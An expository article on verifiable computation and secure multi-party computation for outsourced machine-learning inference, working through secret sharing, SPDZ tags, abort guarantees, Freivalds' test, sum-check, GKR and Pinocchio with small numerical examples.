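# Verifiable computation of machine-learning results when every server may be malicious

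## Outsourced models, secret sharing and security with abort

Verifiable computation is a branch of cryptography that lets customers check work done by computers they do not trust. The computer returns an answer with a proof, a string of data that the customer can check quickly. A correct answer passes the check, and a wrong one fails except with a tiny probability, however the computer's operator tries to cheat. Computer scientists have built such checks since the late 1970s. Over the past decade they have applied them to machine learning, where users seldom own the hardware that produces their answers. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies on the security of language models sold as cloud services. They describe a customer who hands over data and gets back claims about which model ran and how much it consumed.

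Multi-party computation also addresses this worry. Several servers, run by different organisations, compute together on data that none of them can read. The usual guarantee against cheating servers is security with abort, which keeps the data private and the answer correct as long as at least one server is honest. Verifiable computation needs no honest server for correctness, though it may not keep the data private.

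### Two health centres and two hired servers

Suppose one health centre holds a patient's personality questionnaire results, another holds a record of drugs the patient has taken, and they want to combine their data to predict whether the patient uses some further drug. Garg, Ghodsi and colleagues (2018), in *Oursourcing Private Machine Learning via Lightweight Secure Arithmetic Computation*, built this case from a public data set of 1,885 people. They trained a small network, with two layers of 20 neurons, to predict LSD use. On a test set of some 377 people, accuracy was 85.94% with every feature, 76.92% with only the personality scores and basic facts such as age and education, and 83.29% with only the drug records and the same basic facts. Pooling the data therefore raised accuracy by about nine points over what the centre with the questionnaires could achieve alone, and by less than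 three points, or about ten people in the test set, over what the centre with the drug records could achieve alone.

The centres may be barred from sharing their records with each other. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives hospitals that may not export their records as a standard reason for private computation. So the centres hire two servers. Each centre splits its data into pieces and sends one piece to each server. The servers compute on the pieces and return pieces of the prediction, which the centres combine. The centres are clients, which supply inputs and receive the result but run none of the computation. The servers should belong to organisations that will not pool their pieces, such as two competing cloud companies.

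The network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, may be public or private. Both servers hold public weights in the clear, while the owner of private weights splits them into pieces like any other input. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a 2026 competition on private drug screening, in which the model was public and only the candidate drug was secret. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues explain that the drug's owner may lack the GPUs to run the public model themselves. This is a reasonable argument for a large model but a less convincing one for a network of 40 neurons.

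### A network as additions and multiplications

The servers do their arithmetic in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving the set. The integers from 0 to 100 form a finite field if every result is reduced modulo the prime 101, that is, replaced by its remainder on division by 101. For example, 60 + 48 = 108 becomes 7, and −13 becomes 88. Dividing by 7 means multiplying by 29, because 7 × 29 = 203 leaves remainder 1. Real systems use much larger primes, such as 2^61 − 1.

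Network weights are fractions, so they first need converting to integers, usually by multiplying each by a fixed power of two and rounding. With 16 fractional bits, as Pentyala and colleagues use, 1.5 becomes 1.5 × 65,536 = 98,304.

After that, much of a neural network is already in the right form. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and applies an activation function, a simple curve without which the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum. ReLU, the most familiar activation today, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This requires a comparison, which is awkward here. Garg and colleagues squared the sum instead, which makes the whole network an arithmetic circuit, a computation written entirely as additions and multiplications in the field. On their data the change did not lower accuracy; the same network with ReLU scored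 85.68%. But their network was very small, and builders of larger ones have mostly kept comparisons and looked for more efficient ways to compute them.

### Computing on shares

To hide the number 7 from two servers, a client picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 60, and sends it to server 1. It sends server 2 the number that makes the sum equal 7 modulo 101, which is 48. Cryptographers call this additive secret sharing and call the two numbers shares. Adding the shares modulo 101 recovers the secret, but neither share reveals anything about it alone. Server 1's share is random and chosen independently of the secret. Server 2's share could come from any secret, because for each possible secret there is exactly one value of the other share that would produce 48.

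The servers can compute a publicly weighted sum of shared values without communicating. Suppose the second centre holds the value 5 and shares it as 90 and 16. If the public weights on the two inputs are 3 and 2, the neuron's sum is 3 × 7 + 2 × 5 = 31. Server 1 computes 3 × 60 + 2 × 90 = 360, which is 57 modulo 101. Server 2 computes 3 × 48 + 2 × 16 = 176, which is 75 modulo 101. Their results add up to 132, which is 31 modulo 101.

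Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because the product of two sums has cross terms, and each cross term pairs a number on one server with a number on the other. The standard remedy, due to Donald Beaver in 1991, is a multiplication triple: random numbers a, b and c with c = a × b, which the servers hold as shares before the computation begins. To multiply x by y they reveal to each other d = x − a and e = y − b. Since a and b are random and serve only once, d and e look random as well. The product is then

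xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e,

in which the only secrets are a, b and c, each multiplied by a number that both servers now know. So each server can work out its share of xy alone.

For example, two servers can multiply x = 7 and y = 5 modulo 101 using a = 20, b = 33 and c = 54 (20 × 33 = 660, which is 54 modulo 101). The shares of a are 50 and 71, those of b are 10 and 23, and those of c are 99 and 56. The servers open d = 7 − 20 = 88 and e = 5 − 33 = 73. Server 1 gets 44, including the d·e term, which only one server should add, and server 2 gets 92. Their sum is 136, which is 35 modulo 101, the product of 7 and 5.

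This is why public weights require so much less computation and communication. With public weights, the health centres' network needs a triple only for each squaring, a few dozen in all. With secret weights, it also needs one for every product of a weight and an input, about a thousand more. Each layer of secret multiplications also requires a round trip between the servers, which may be in different cities.

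Comparisons take even more work, because no server can tell the sign of a number from its own share. If server 1 holds 60, for example, the secret is 7 when server 2 holds 48 and −7 when server 2 holds 34. Pentyala and colleagues use a different technique for comparisons, which splits the comparison function itself into two keys.

### A server that does not follow the protocol

Everything so far assumes that the servers follow the protocol. Cryptographers call an adversary passive if it follows the protocol and only tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A malicious, or active, adversary may make the parties it controls deviate from the protocol in any way. Most work on private inference assumes a passive adversary. Pentyala and colleagues said this of the field in November 2026 and made the same assumption themselves. Zhou and colleagues find that cryptographic work on language models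 generally assumes that the provider may try to learn secrets but will follow the protocol.

That is a big concession, because a dishonest server can change the result without being noticed. In the example above, server 2 should return 75 as its share of the neuron's sum. If its operator returns 78 instead, the clients reconstruct 34 instead of 31 and see nothing wrong, because 78 is as plausible a random number as 75. The operator can thus shift the secret by exactly the amount he chooses without learning it. Garg and colleagues warn that a small, well-chosen change to a classifier's input can change the predicted class.

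Tampering can also leak secrets. Xue and colleagues explain that an operator can add a small error just before a comparison and see whether the final answer changes. If it does, the hidden number was close to the threshold. A protocol that fails to detect tampering therefore cannot guarantee privacy against a malicious server either.

### A tag that no single server can forge

*Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) introduced SPDZ, the remedy on which much later work builds. The servers hold shares of one secret key, a random field element that none of them knows. Along with their shares of each secret value, they hold shares of a tag, the key multiplied by the value. Earlier protocols put a separate tag on each server's share for each other server to check, so the work grew with the square of the number of servers. Because SPDZ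 tags the value itself, the work grows in proportion to the number of servers.

The tag of x plus the tag of y is the tag of x + y, and a tag multiplied by a public constant is the tag of the value multiplied by that constant, so the servers perform the same operations on tags as on values. To multiply two secret values, they use triples whose members also have tags.

Let the key be 30 and the value 7. The tag is 30 × 7 = 210, which is 8 modulo 101. The two servers hold:

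| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Key | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Tag | 70 | 39 | 8 |

Now suppose the operator of server 2 wants to replace the value 7 with 10. He announces 51 instead of 48, which makes the sum 10. But the tag for 10 is 30 × 10 = 300, which is 98 modulo 101, so he must also raise the shared tag from 8 to 98 by adding 90 to his own share of it. This correction is the key times 3, the amount he added to the value. He knows his own half of the key, 18, but nothing about server 1's half, which could be any number from 0 to 100. Each possibility requires a different correction, because 3 has an inverse modulo 101, and all are equally likely, so his guess succeeds with probability 1/101.

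The tag, like the key, must stay split into shares. An operator who saw both the value 7 and the whole tag 8 could divide the tag by the value, multiplying 8 by 29 (the inverse of 7 modulo 101) to get 232, which reduces to the key, 30.

Nobody can check a tag without the key, but anyone who has the key can forge tags. Damgård and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg" problem. Their solution is to delay the check until the end of the computation, so the servers first open masked values such as d and e without checking them. At the end, they combine all the opened values, and their shares of the matching tags, into a single random sum. They reveal the key and check the combined tag only after each server has committed to its share of that tag.

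A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. Hiding means that an adversary who names two messages and receives a commitment to one of them cannot do better than guessing which one it was. Binding means that the committer cannot later open the commitment to different data. In practice, one can commit by publishing a cryptographic hash of the data concatenated with a random string. Without the random string, anyone could find out whether a commitment hid "yes" or "no" by hashing both.

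More recent versions of the check, such as the one Xue and colleagues use, never reveal the key, so it can be reused. Each server takes its tag share and subtracts its key share times the announced value. In the example, server 1 gets 70 − 12 × 10 = −50, which is 51 modulo 101. If server 2 computes its result honestly, it gets 39 − 18 × 10 = −141, or 61. The two results add up to zero for an untampered value. Here 51 + 61 is 11, so server 1 stops the protocol. As before, both servers commit to their results before revealing them. Otherwise, server 2's operator could see the 51, reply 50 and make the total zero.

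A 1 in 101 chance that a lie passes is far too high for security, but the chance falls as the field grows. When one check covers many opened values at once, the chance that a lie passes is below 2 divided by the number of field elements. Xue and colleagues use three independent tags modulo 2^61 − 1, and they estimate the total chance of an undetected lie across four billion checked batches at about 2^−148.

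The field also matters because cheating is easier in the arithmetic modulo 2^64 that ordinary processors use, where 2 has no inverse. A cheater who shifts a value by 2^63 must correct the tag by 0 if the key is even or by 2^63 if it is odd, so he guesses right half the time. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) describes how a later protocol extended SPDZ to this kind of arithmetic, and how the MASCOT and Overdrive protocols made the preparatory phase more efficient.

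That phase takes most of the computation and communication, because the triples themselves can be false. A tag shows that nobody changed a number after it was tagged, but not that c equalled a × b to begin with. If c is off by some amount, the product is off by the same amount. SPDZ checks each triple by using up a second one. The servers draw a random number t that nobody could predict, and compute from the two triples a quantity that should be zero. If the first triple is off by u and the second by v, the quantity is t·u − v. A cheat has to fix u and v before seeing t, so a false first triple passes with probability one in the size of the field. For three servers on one local network in 2012, preparing a single multiplication took about 13 milliseconds and performing it about 0.05. Preparation still requires a lot of data. For a single query to BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about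 110 million parameters, Xue and colleagues put the preparatory data at 17.1 gigabytes with passive security and 37.6 gigabytes for a dealer-based protocol with malicious security.

### What security with abort promises

Cryptographers define security with abort by comparing a protocol with an ideal world in which everyone sends their input to a trusted party, which computes the result. In that world, the adversary chooses the inputs of the parties it controls, receives its own output first, and then decides whether the honest parties get theirs. The protocol is secure with abort if a malicious adversary who controls all but one of the servers can achieve no more against it than in the ideal world, except with negligible probability. Honest clients' inputs therefore stay private and any result that arrives is correct, but the adversary may block it.

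The definition guarantees correctness only for the inputs the parties supply. If the weights are private, their owner may supply worse weights than the ones it advertised, because parties choose their own inputs in the imaginary world too. Holding the owner to a particular model requires something extra, such as having the owner publish a commitment to the weights in advance.

The adversary may also look at its output and then refuse to continue. For example, a server operator who receives the prediction can read it and withhold it from the others.

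### Why delivery needs an honest majority

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that no protocol can also rule out refusal in general once half the participants may be dishonest. The theorem concerns a task that looks much simpler than running a network: two processors exchange messages over r rounds to agree on a random bit. One of them may be faulty, and in the proof it only needs to follow the protocol for a while and then stop sending messages.

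If a processor's partner stops responding, the processor must still output a bit. So at every point in the exchange it has a fallback bit, the bit it would output if it received no more messages. Before the first message, the two processors' fallback bits are independent, so they agree with probability ½ if neither is biased. After the last message, the fallback bits are the final outputs, which agree with probability at least ½ + ε, where ε measures how well the protocol works (½ if the two always agree). The probability of agreement must therefore rise at some point during the exchange.

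The faulty processor waits for such a message and checks its own fallback bit. If the bit has the value the attacker wants, the processor sends the message, which makes its partner's fallback bit more likely to match its own. Otherwise it quits, leaving the partner with an older bit that is less closely correlated with its own. Cleve lists 4r + 1 strategies of this sort and shows that, on average, they bias the honest processor's bit away from fifty-fifty by at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them achieves that much. For a ten-round protocol that always ends in agreement, this bound is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percentage points. The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of rounds, and cryptographers want a cheat's advantage to fall much faster than that. Larger groups do no better, because each half of the group can act as one of the two processors.

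No two-party protocol can guarantee output delivery for every function, because the parties could use it to toss a coin that neither could bias, which Cleve showed to be impossible. Each party would enter a random bit, with a default bit replacing the input of anyone who refused to take part, and the protocol would return 0 if the bits matched and 1 if they differed.

Bhadauria, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing the Use of the Honest Majority in YOSO MPC*, give a more direct reason, which applies to protocols that end by decrypting a result with a key split among several holders. If the honest holders must be able to finish without the dishonest ones, who outnumber them, then the dishonest holders have enough pieces to decrypt by themselves, and privacy is lost. The health centres have the same problem, because an honest majority of two servers requires both to be honest. Additive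 sharing needs both shares, so either operator can block the answer by sending nothing, and any scheme that let one server finish alone would also let it read everything.

Protocols can still discourage refusal by identifying who cheated, which plain security with abort does not do. Damgård and colleagues note that identifying the culprit was possible, but they did not know how to do it while keeping the work proportional to the number of players. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas (2014) made identification a formal goal in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*. Under identifiable abort, whenever a protocol fails, all the honest parties agree on at least one party that cheated. They can exclude that party and start again, so a company that wants to be hired again has a reason not to cheat. Cohen, Doerner and colleagues report in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable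 Abort via Vindicating Release* that the added overhead is substantial, because the known constructions rely on heavy tools such as general zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

Guaranteed output delivery, also called robustness, is the strongest of these properties. It ensures that honest parties get the correct result whatever the dishonest parties do. It requires an honest majority, but perhaps only briefly. Bhadauria and colleagues let committees with dishonest majorities do nearly all the work on encrypted data, and use one committee with an honest majority only for the final decryption. Each member of that committee does an amount of work that does not depend on the size of the computation.

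In *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*, Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025) add a third party that may be curious but always follows the protocol. When one server accuses another of cheating, the third party checks the accusation against commitments. If the accusation is correct, it releases a key that lets the remaining servers recover the cheating server's share and continue without restarting. The scheme tolerates cheating by all but two of the servers, and Wang and colleagues describe its speed as slightly below SPDZ's. It doesn't contradict Cleve's theorem, because it relies on a party that never misbehaves.

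### When every server colludes

Security with abort and identifiable abort both assume that at least one server is honest, and guaranteed delivery assumes an honest majority or a dependable outside party. Two cloud companies may well meet the first assumption, but both could be compromised at once if they have the same owner, rent space in the same building, or receive the same court order.

Suppose the operators of both servers in the example pool their shares. They add 12 and 18 to get the key, 30, and add 60 and 48 modulo 101 to get the patient's value, 7, so the value is no longer private. To make the clients accept 10 instead, they multiply 30 by 10 modulo 101 to get the tag, 98, and split it into two random-looking shares. Because they know the key, their forgery is certain to pass, where a guess would have had a 1 in 101 chance, and using a field with 2^61 elements would not prevent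 this. The servers ran the check on each other, so no honest server is left to abort the protocol.

Keeping the key to themselves and checking the tags at the end would not help the clients either. Colluding operators hold both shares of every value and of its tag, so they can reconstruct both and divide the tag by any nonzero value to recover the key. With a value of 7 and a tag of 8, the key is 8/7 = 30 modulo 101.

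The tag protects a client only while at least one operator keeps a number hidden from the others. If the operators share everything with one another, the client needs another form of protection.

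## Checking the work of one untrusted machine, 1977 to 2013

A client who cannot count on any server to be honest has to check the answer itself. The check must take less work than the computation, or the client would have no reason to use a server. Such a check has existed since 1977 for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, where each layer multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights.

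### Freivalds' test for matrix products

The schoolbook method uses n³ multiplications to multiply two n × n matrices. Faster methods are complicated and have large constant factors, according to a University of Edinburgh lecture on randomised algorithms. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking a product takes about n² steps.

Suppose a server returns a matrix C and its operator claims that C = AB. To check this, the client picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which are equal if C = AB. This takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices. For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute AB by the standard method.

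The product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], written row by row, is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the operator returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The client works modulo 101 and draws r = (3, 5). Br is (45, 61), and A(Br) is (167, 379), or (66, 76) modulo 101. Cr is (167, 384), or (66, 81) modulo 101. The second entries, 76 and 81, differ, so the client rejects C.

The false entry is too large by 1, and the test multiplies that error by the second entry of r. The test would have missed the error only if that entry of r had been 0, which happens with probability 1/101. The same bound holds however many entries of C are wrong. For any wrong entry, if every entry of r except the one that multiplies it is fixed, exactly one value of the remaining entry makes the errors in that row cancel. Repeating the test with k independent vectors lowers the probability to 1/101^k, and a single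 test in a field of 2^61 − 1 elements lowers it to about 2^−61.

The operator must not know r before he commits to C. If he knew that r would be (3, 5), he could add 5 to the first entry of the bottom row and subtract 3 from the second. The altered row (48, 47) would give 48 × 3 + 47 × 5 = 379, the same as the true row. Every protocol below also requires the server to fix its answer before it receives a random challenge.

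Freivalds' test checks one matrix product at a time. A neural network applies an activation function between products, so a client that relied on this test alone would have to receive every layer's results and apply the activations itself. It would be better to check only the final output.

### The sum-check protocol

In the early 1990s, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, which lets a client verify the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of points while evaluating the polynomial at only one. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, presents the protocol in a standard form with a proof.

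Let g = 2·x1·x2 + x1, and let the server's operator claim that g sums to 4 when x1 and x2 each run over the bits 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true. The client and server proceed one variable at a time, working modulo 101:

| Round | Server sends | Client adds its values at 0 and 1 | Client's random challenge | Polynomial at the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x | 0 + 4 = 4, the claimed sum | 10 | 40 |
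| 2 | 20x + 10 | 10 + 30 = 40, the value from round 1 | 7 | 150, which is 49 |

In round 1 the server leaves x1 open and sums over x2, which gives x + 3x = 4x. The client checks this against the claimed total and replies with 10. This fixes x1 at 10, so the remaining claim is that the sum over x2 is 40. In round 2 no variable is left to sum over, so the server sends g(10, x) = 20x + 10. The client sends its last challenge, 7, and evaluates g(10, 7) itself. It gets 2 × 10 × 7 + 10 = 150, or 49 modulo 101, which matches the server's polynomial at x = 7, so it accepts.

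Suppose the operator claims 5. In round 1 he needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so he sends 5x instead of 4x. The challenge 10 turns this into a claim that the remaining sum is 50, when it is 40. In the next round he can send 30x + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 40, which add up to 50. But at the challenge 7 this polynomial gives 220, which reduces to 18, while the client's own evaluation gives 49.

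He would have gone undetected if either challenge had been 0, because 5x equals 4x at that point and 30x + 10 equals 20x + 10. A false claim passes a round only when the challenge is a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree, and two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. With m variables and degree at most d in each, the soundness error, the largest probability that a false claim passes, is therefore at most md divided by the number of field elements, which is 2/101 here.

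With 30 variables, the server must add up about a billion terms, but the client reads only 30 short polynomials. If each has degree 2 and the field has 2^61 − 1 elements, the soundness error is about 2^−55. This bound holds even against an operator with unlimited computing power, because it comes from counting the points where polynomials agree and doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute.

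### From one sum to a whole circuit

At the end of sum-check, the client must evaluate the polynomial at a random point. That was easy for g, but a neural network's polynomial would involve the values inside the network, which only the server has. Goldwasser and colleagues solved this in 2008 by having the server prove the result of that evaluation with another sum-check on the layer below, repeating this layer by layer down to the input, which the client knows.

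Goldwasser and colleagues first turn each layer of the circuit into a polynomial. For example, if a layer has two values, 7 at position 0 and 5 at position 1, the line 7 − 2x passes through both. The line also has a value at every other point of the field: at x = 10 it gives −13, which is 88 modulo 101. A layer with 2^s values gets a polynomial in s variables, one for each bit of the position. (Goldwasser and colleagues label positions with a larger set of symbols than bits, but most later versions use bits.) If a cheating server changes a single value in the layer, the polynomial changes almost everywhere, so a check at one random point will probably reveal it. This follows from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma: a nonzero polynomial of total degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. The University of Illinois lecture *Freivalds Trick and Schwartz-Zippel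 Lemma* (2019) presents the lemma as a generalisation of Freivalds' test.

Each gate takes its two inputs from the layer below, so a layer's polynomial at any point is a sum over all pairs of positions (k, l) in the layer below. Each term is the sum or product of the values at k and l, multiplied by a wiring polynomial that marks which pairs feed a gate. Sum-check applies to sums of this form.

The smallest example is a single gate that multiplies 7 by 5. Only the pair k = 0, l = 1 feeds it, and (1 − k)·l is 1 for that pair and 0 for the other three. The claim that the output is 35 becomes the claim that

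(1 − k)·l·(7 − 2k)·(7 − 2l)

sums to 35 over bits k and l. The server sends 10k² − 45k + 35, and the client replies with 10. The server sends 16·l·(7 − 2l), and the client replies with 7. This leaves the client needing the expression at (10, 7) to equal 24.

The client computes the wiring factor itself as −9 × 7 = −63, which is 38 modulo 101. The server supplies the values of the layer's polynomial at 10 and 7, which are 88 and 94, and the client confirms that 38 × 88 × 94 is 24 modulo 101.

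One claim about the output has become two claims about the layer below, and if the number of claims doubled at every layer, the work would grow exponentially with depth. So the server sends the layer's polynomial restricted to the line through the two points, here 88 + 6t, which gives 88 at t = 0 and 94 at t = 1. The client picks a random t, say 4. The point on the line is then 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, or 99, and the claimed value is 88 + 24 = 112, or 11. This leaves one claim, that the layer's polynomial is 11 at the point 99. In a deeper circuit, the next sum-check would start from this claim. Here the layer below is the input, so the client computes 7 − 2 × 99 = −191, which is 11, and accepts.

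An operator who lied about the output would have to make a false claim about each layer in turn, down to the input, where the client checks the claim against its own copy.

Earlier interactive proofs assumed a prover of almost magical power, whom theorists named Merlin. Even for easy problems, the honest prover in those protocols needed more than polynomial time. The 2008 paper is subtitled *Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, because its prover is an ordinary computer that runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. The client's running time is nearly linear in the length of the input, and it grows with the circuit's depth but only polylogarithmically with the circuit's size. The protocol therefore suits wide, shallow circuits, which do many operations in parallel.

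The client must also evaluate the wiring polynomials, and reading the whole circuit to do so could take as long as running it. If the wiring follows a regular pattern, the client can evaluate a short formula instead. For an irregular circuit, it can do the slow part before it sees the input, because the points at which it evaluates the polynomials depend only on its own random numbers. It does this work again for each proof.

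Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, bounds the probability that a false claim about a circuit's output goes undetected, for circuits whose gates add, multiply or cube. If the circuit has 2^s outputs and d layers, and each layer reads 2^s wires, the bound is s + d(8s + 1), divided by the size of the field. With 100 layers and about a million wires in each (s = 20), the numerator is 16,120, so in a field of 2^61 − 1 elements the bound is about 2^−47.

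### Replacing the client with a hash function

The same circuit would take about 40 rounds of sum-check per layer, or 4,000 in all. If the server is in another city and each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the client waits more than three minutes for messages alone. The client also has to stay online throughout, and it cannot convince anyone else that the result is correct, since an outsider cannot know that the challenges were random.

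Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way round this in 1986, originally for protocols in which people prove their identity. It works when the client sends only random numbers, as in sum-check and the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues. The server computes each challenge itself by hashing everything up to that point. In the sum-check example, it would hash the polynomial g, the claimed sum 4 and its message 4x, and reduce the hash to a field element to get the first challenge. It would then hash all of that together with 20x + 10 to get the second. The finished proof is a file containing only the server's messages. Anyone can recompute the hashes and run the client's checks.

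The server must still fix a message before it can compute the challenge, which is the hash of that message. If the operator changes the message to suit a challenge, the challenge changes too.

But the operator can now retry in private as often as he likes, whereas a live client would notice a hundred failed attempts. With a hash function, the operator in the toy example could try about a hundred variants of a false message until one produced a challenge that let it through. In a field of 2^61 elements, a false claim gets past any one round of Kim's protocol with probability at most 4/2^61, so he would need around 2^59 attempts, a large but feasible amount of hashing. Kim's system draws its challenges from a field of about 2^124 elements, which makes this attack infeasible.

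The transform also weakens soundness, which no longer holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. The usual proof treats the hash function as truly random, which no real hash function is. Kim's bounds cover only the interactive version, and other researchers have found protocols that the transform makes unsafe.

Goldwasser and colleagues removed the interaction without that idealisation, using a method by Yael Kalai and Ran Raz. Each server message in their protocol depends on only a short stretch of recent challenges. The server can therefore write out its reply to every possible stretch, and the client fetches the replies it needs with private information retrieval, a technique for reading a database entry without revealing which one. This takes one message in each direction. Unlike a Fiat–Shamir proof, which convinces anyone, the result convinces only the client that made the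 queries.

### The 2010 definition of verifiable computation

Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2009), in *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, which the CRYPTO conference published in 2010, gave the problem its name and a formal definition. A verifiable computation scheme for a function F has four algorithms, and the cryptographer Dario Fiore still set out his subject with the same four in a 2024 talk:

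- **KeyGen** takes F and produces a public key for the server and a secret key for the client.
- **ProbGen** turns an input x into an encoded input, which the client sends to the server, and a secret value, which the client keeps.
- **Compute**, the server's algorithm, turns the encoded input into an encoded output.
- **Verify** uses the client's secrets to recover F(x) from the encoded output, or rejects it.

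An honest server's answer must always pass. A dishonest operator limited to a feasible amount of computation must have only a negligible chance of making the client accept a wrong value. The client must also do much less work on each input than computing F would take. KeyGen is exempt and may take as long as running the whole circuit, because the client runs it once and reuses the keys for many inputs.

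Because only the client holds the secret key, it makes no difference whether one company runs the computation or ten run it and collude.

Gennaro and colleagues also built a scheme that meets the definition. Its checking time grows with the length of the output, whatever the size of F, and the server learns neither the input nor the output. But it relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and was then far too slow for this use. The client must also hide from the operator whether it accepted an answer, because the operator could use that information to attack the scheme.

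Two years later, *How to Delegate and Verify in Public*, by Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan, extended the definition so that anyone can submit an input and anyone can check the result. The verification key is public, and the client can safely reveal that it caught the server cheating.

### How Pinocchio makes a short proof

*Pinocchio* (Parno, Howell and colleagues, 2013) presented the first general-purpose system that could check the results of some programs faster than an ordinary computer could run them. It compiles a program written in a subset of C into an arithmetic circuit and proves that the circuit ran correctly.

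Take the circuit that computes (a + b) × (c × d), with a = 2, b = 3, c = 3 and d = 4. It has two multiplication gates. One computes 3 × 4 = 12 and the other 5 × 12 = 60. Assign the numbers x = 1 and x = 2 to these gates and draw three lines through their values:

| | Gate at x = 1 | Gate at x = 2 | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left input | 3 | 5 | V = 2x + 1 |
| Right input | 4 | 12 | W = 8x − 4 |
| Output | 12 | 60 | Y = 48x − 36 |

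Both gates are correct exactly when V·W − Y is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, which means that (x − 1)(x − 2) divides it without remainder. Here V·W − Y = 16x² − 48x + 32 = 16(x − 1)(x − 2), so the quotient is 16. If the operator claims an output of 61, Y becomes 49x − 37 and V·W − Y is −1 at x = 2, so the division leaves a remainder.

The server can build its lines only by multiplying each wire's fixed polynomials by that wire's value and adding the results. These polynomials record which gates the wire feeds and on which side it enters. The addition a + b needs no gate because both wires contribute to the same left input. Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry, Bryan Parno and Mariana Raykova had introduced this encoding, the quadratic arithmetic program, shortly before.

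Comparing whole polynomials would be slow for a circuit with a million gates, so Pinocchio compares them at one random point s. If s is 10, then V·W − Y = 21 × 76 − 444 = 1,152, and the quotient times (10 − 1)(10 − 2) is 16 × 72 = 1,152. With the false output, the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 2 for any constant the operator offers as a quotient, so they agree on at most two points.

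The operator must not know s, however. If he knew that s was 10, he could offer the quotient 79, and the false output 61 would pass the check modulo 101. In the sum-check protocol the challenge arrives after the server's message, whereas Pinocchio fixes the challenge before the server starts and hides it. KeyGen picks s and publishes values such as g^s and g^(s²), where g is a point on an elliptic curve and g^k means k copies of g combined by the curve's operation. Nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from these values, but the server can combine them to get g^V(s), because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents.

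To check V·W − Y, the client has to multiply two hidden numbers. It uses a pairing, an operation on elliptic-curve points that can multiply hidden exponents only once, which is enough for a check with a single multiplication. The proof contains the hidden values of V, W, Y and the quotient, three elements to show that the server built each polynomial from the permitted pieces, and one to show that it used the same wire values in all of them. The whole proof is eight elements, or 288 bytes, for a circuit of any size.

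Pinocchio needs neither interaction nor the Fiat–Shamir transform, but someone must choose s. A client can safely use keys it made itself, but anyone else who uses them has to trust that their maker deleted s. For this reason, Segers (2019), in *Verifiable MPC from blockchain*, assigns key generation to a trusted party. Each new program also needs new keys. The security proof rests on assumptions that Parno and colleagues admit are hard to test. One is that anyone who produces certain pairs of curve points must know how to build them from the published points. This assumption also makes Pinocchio's proofs proofs of knowledge.

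### What it cost in 2013

Parno and colleagues ran their tests on one core of a laptop. The secret-key check is for a client who made the keys and kept s.

| Program | Multiplication gates | Making keys | Proving | Check, public key | Check, secret key | Running it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1,000 × 1,000 matrix times a vector | 1,000 | 1.5 s | 0.9 s | 58.9 ms | 10.1 ms | 12.4 ms |
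| Product of two 110 × 110 matrices | 1,343,100 | 299.3 s | 1,127.8 s | 882.2 ms | 15.4 ms | 15.5 ms |
| Polynomial in five variables | 571,046 | 127.1 s | 711.6 s | 12.7 ms | 11.1 ms | 12.9 ms |
| Matching a small pattern in an image | 277,745 | 67.0 s | 144.4 s | 11.4 ms | 10.1 ms | 0.4 ms |

For the two 110 × 110 matrices, the server took nearly 19 minutes to prove the result, about 73,000 times as long as the 15.5 milliseconds needed to compute it. A client with the secret key could check the proof in a tenth of a millisecond less than it would take to multiply the matrices. A client with only the public key had to process all 36,300 numbers in the inputs and output, which took 57 times as long as the multiplication. Counting the time to make the keys, Parno and colleagues put the median break-even point against direct execution at 70,000 runs with the secret key and 605,000 with the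 public one.

The fixed matrix gives a far better result and matters most for a network with public weights. Multiplying by a constant needs no gate, so a million multiplications require only a thousand gates and the proof takes under a second. Secret weights require much more computation, as they do on secret-shared data.

Image matching is slow to prove for its size because it makes many comparisons. Pinocchio has to split a number into bits before comparing it with another, which takes 33 gates for a 32-bit number. A network with ReLU activations would need about as many gates at every neuron, while the squaring activation that Garg and colleagues chose for their drug-use network needs one.

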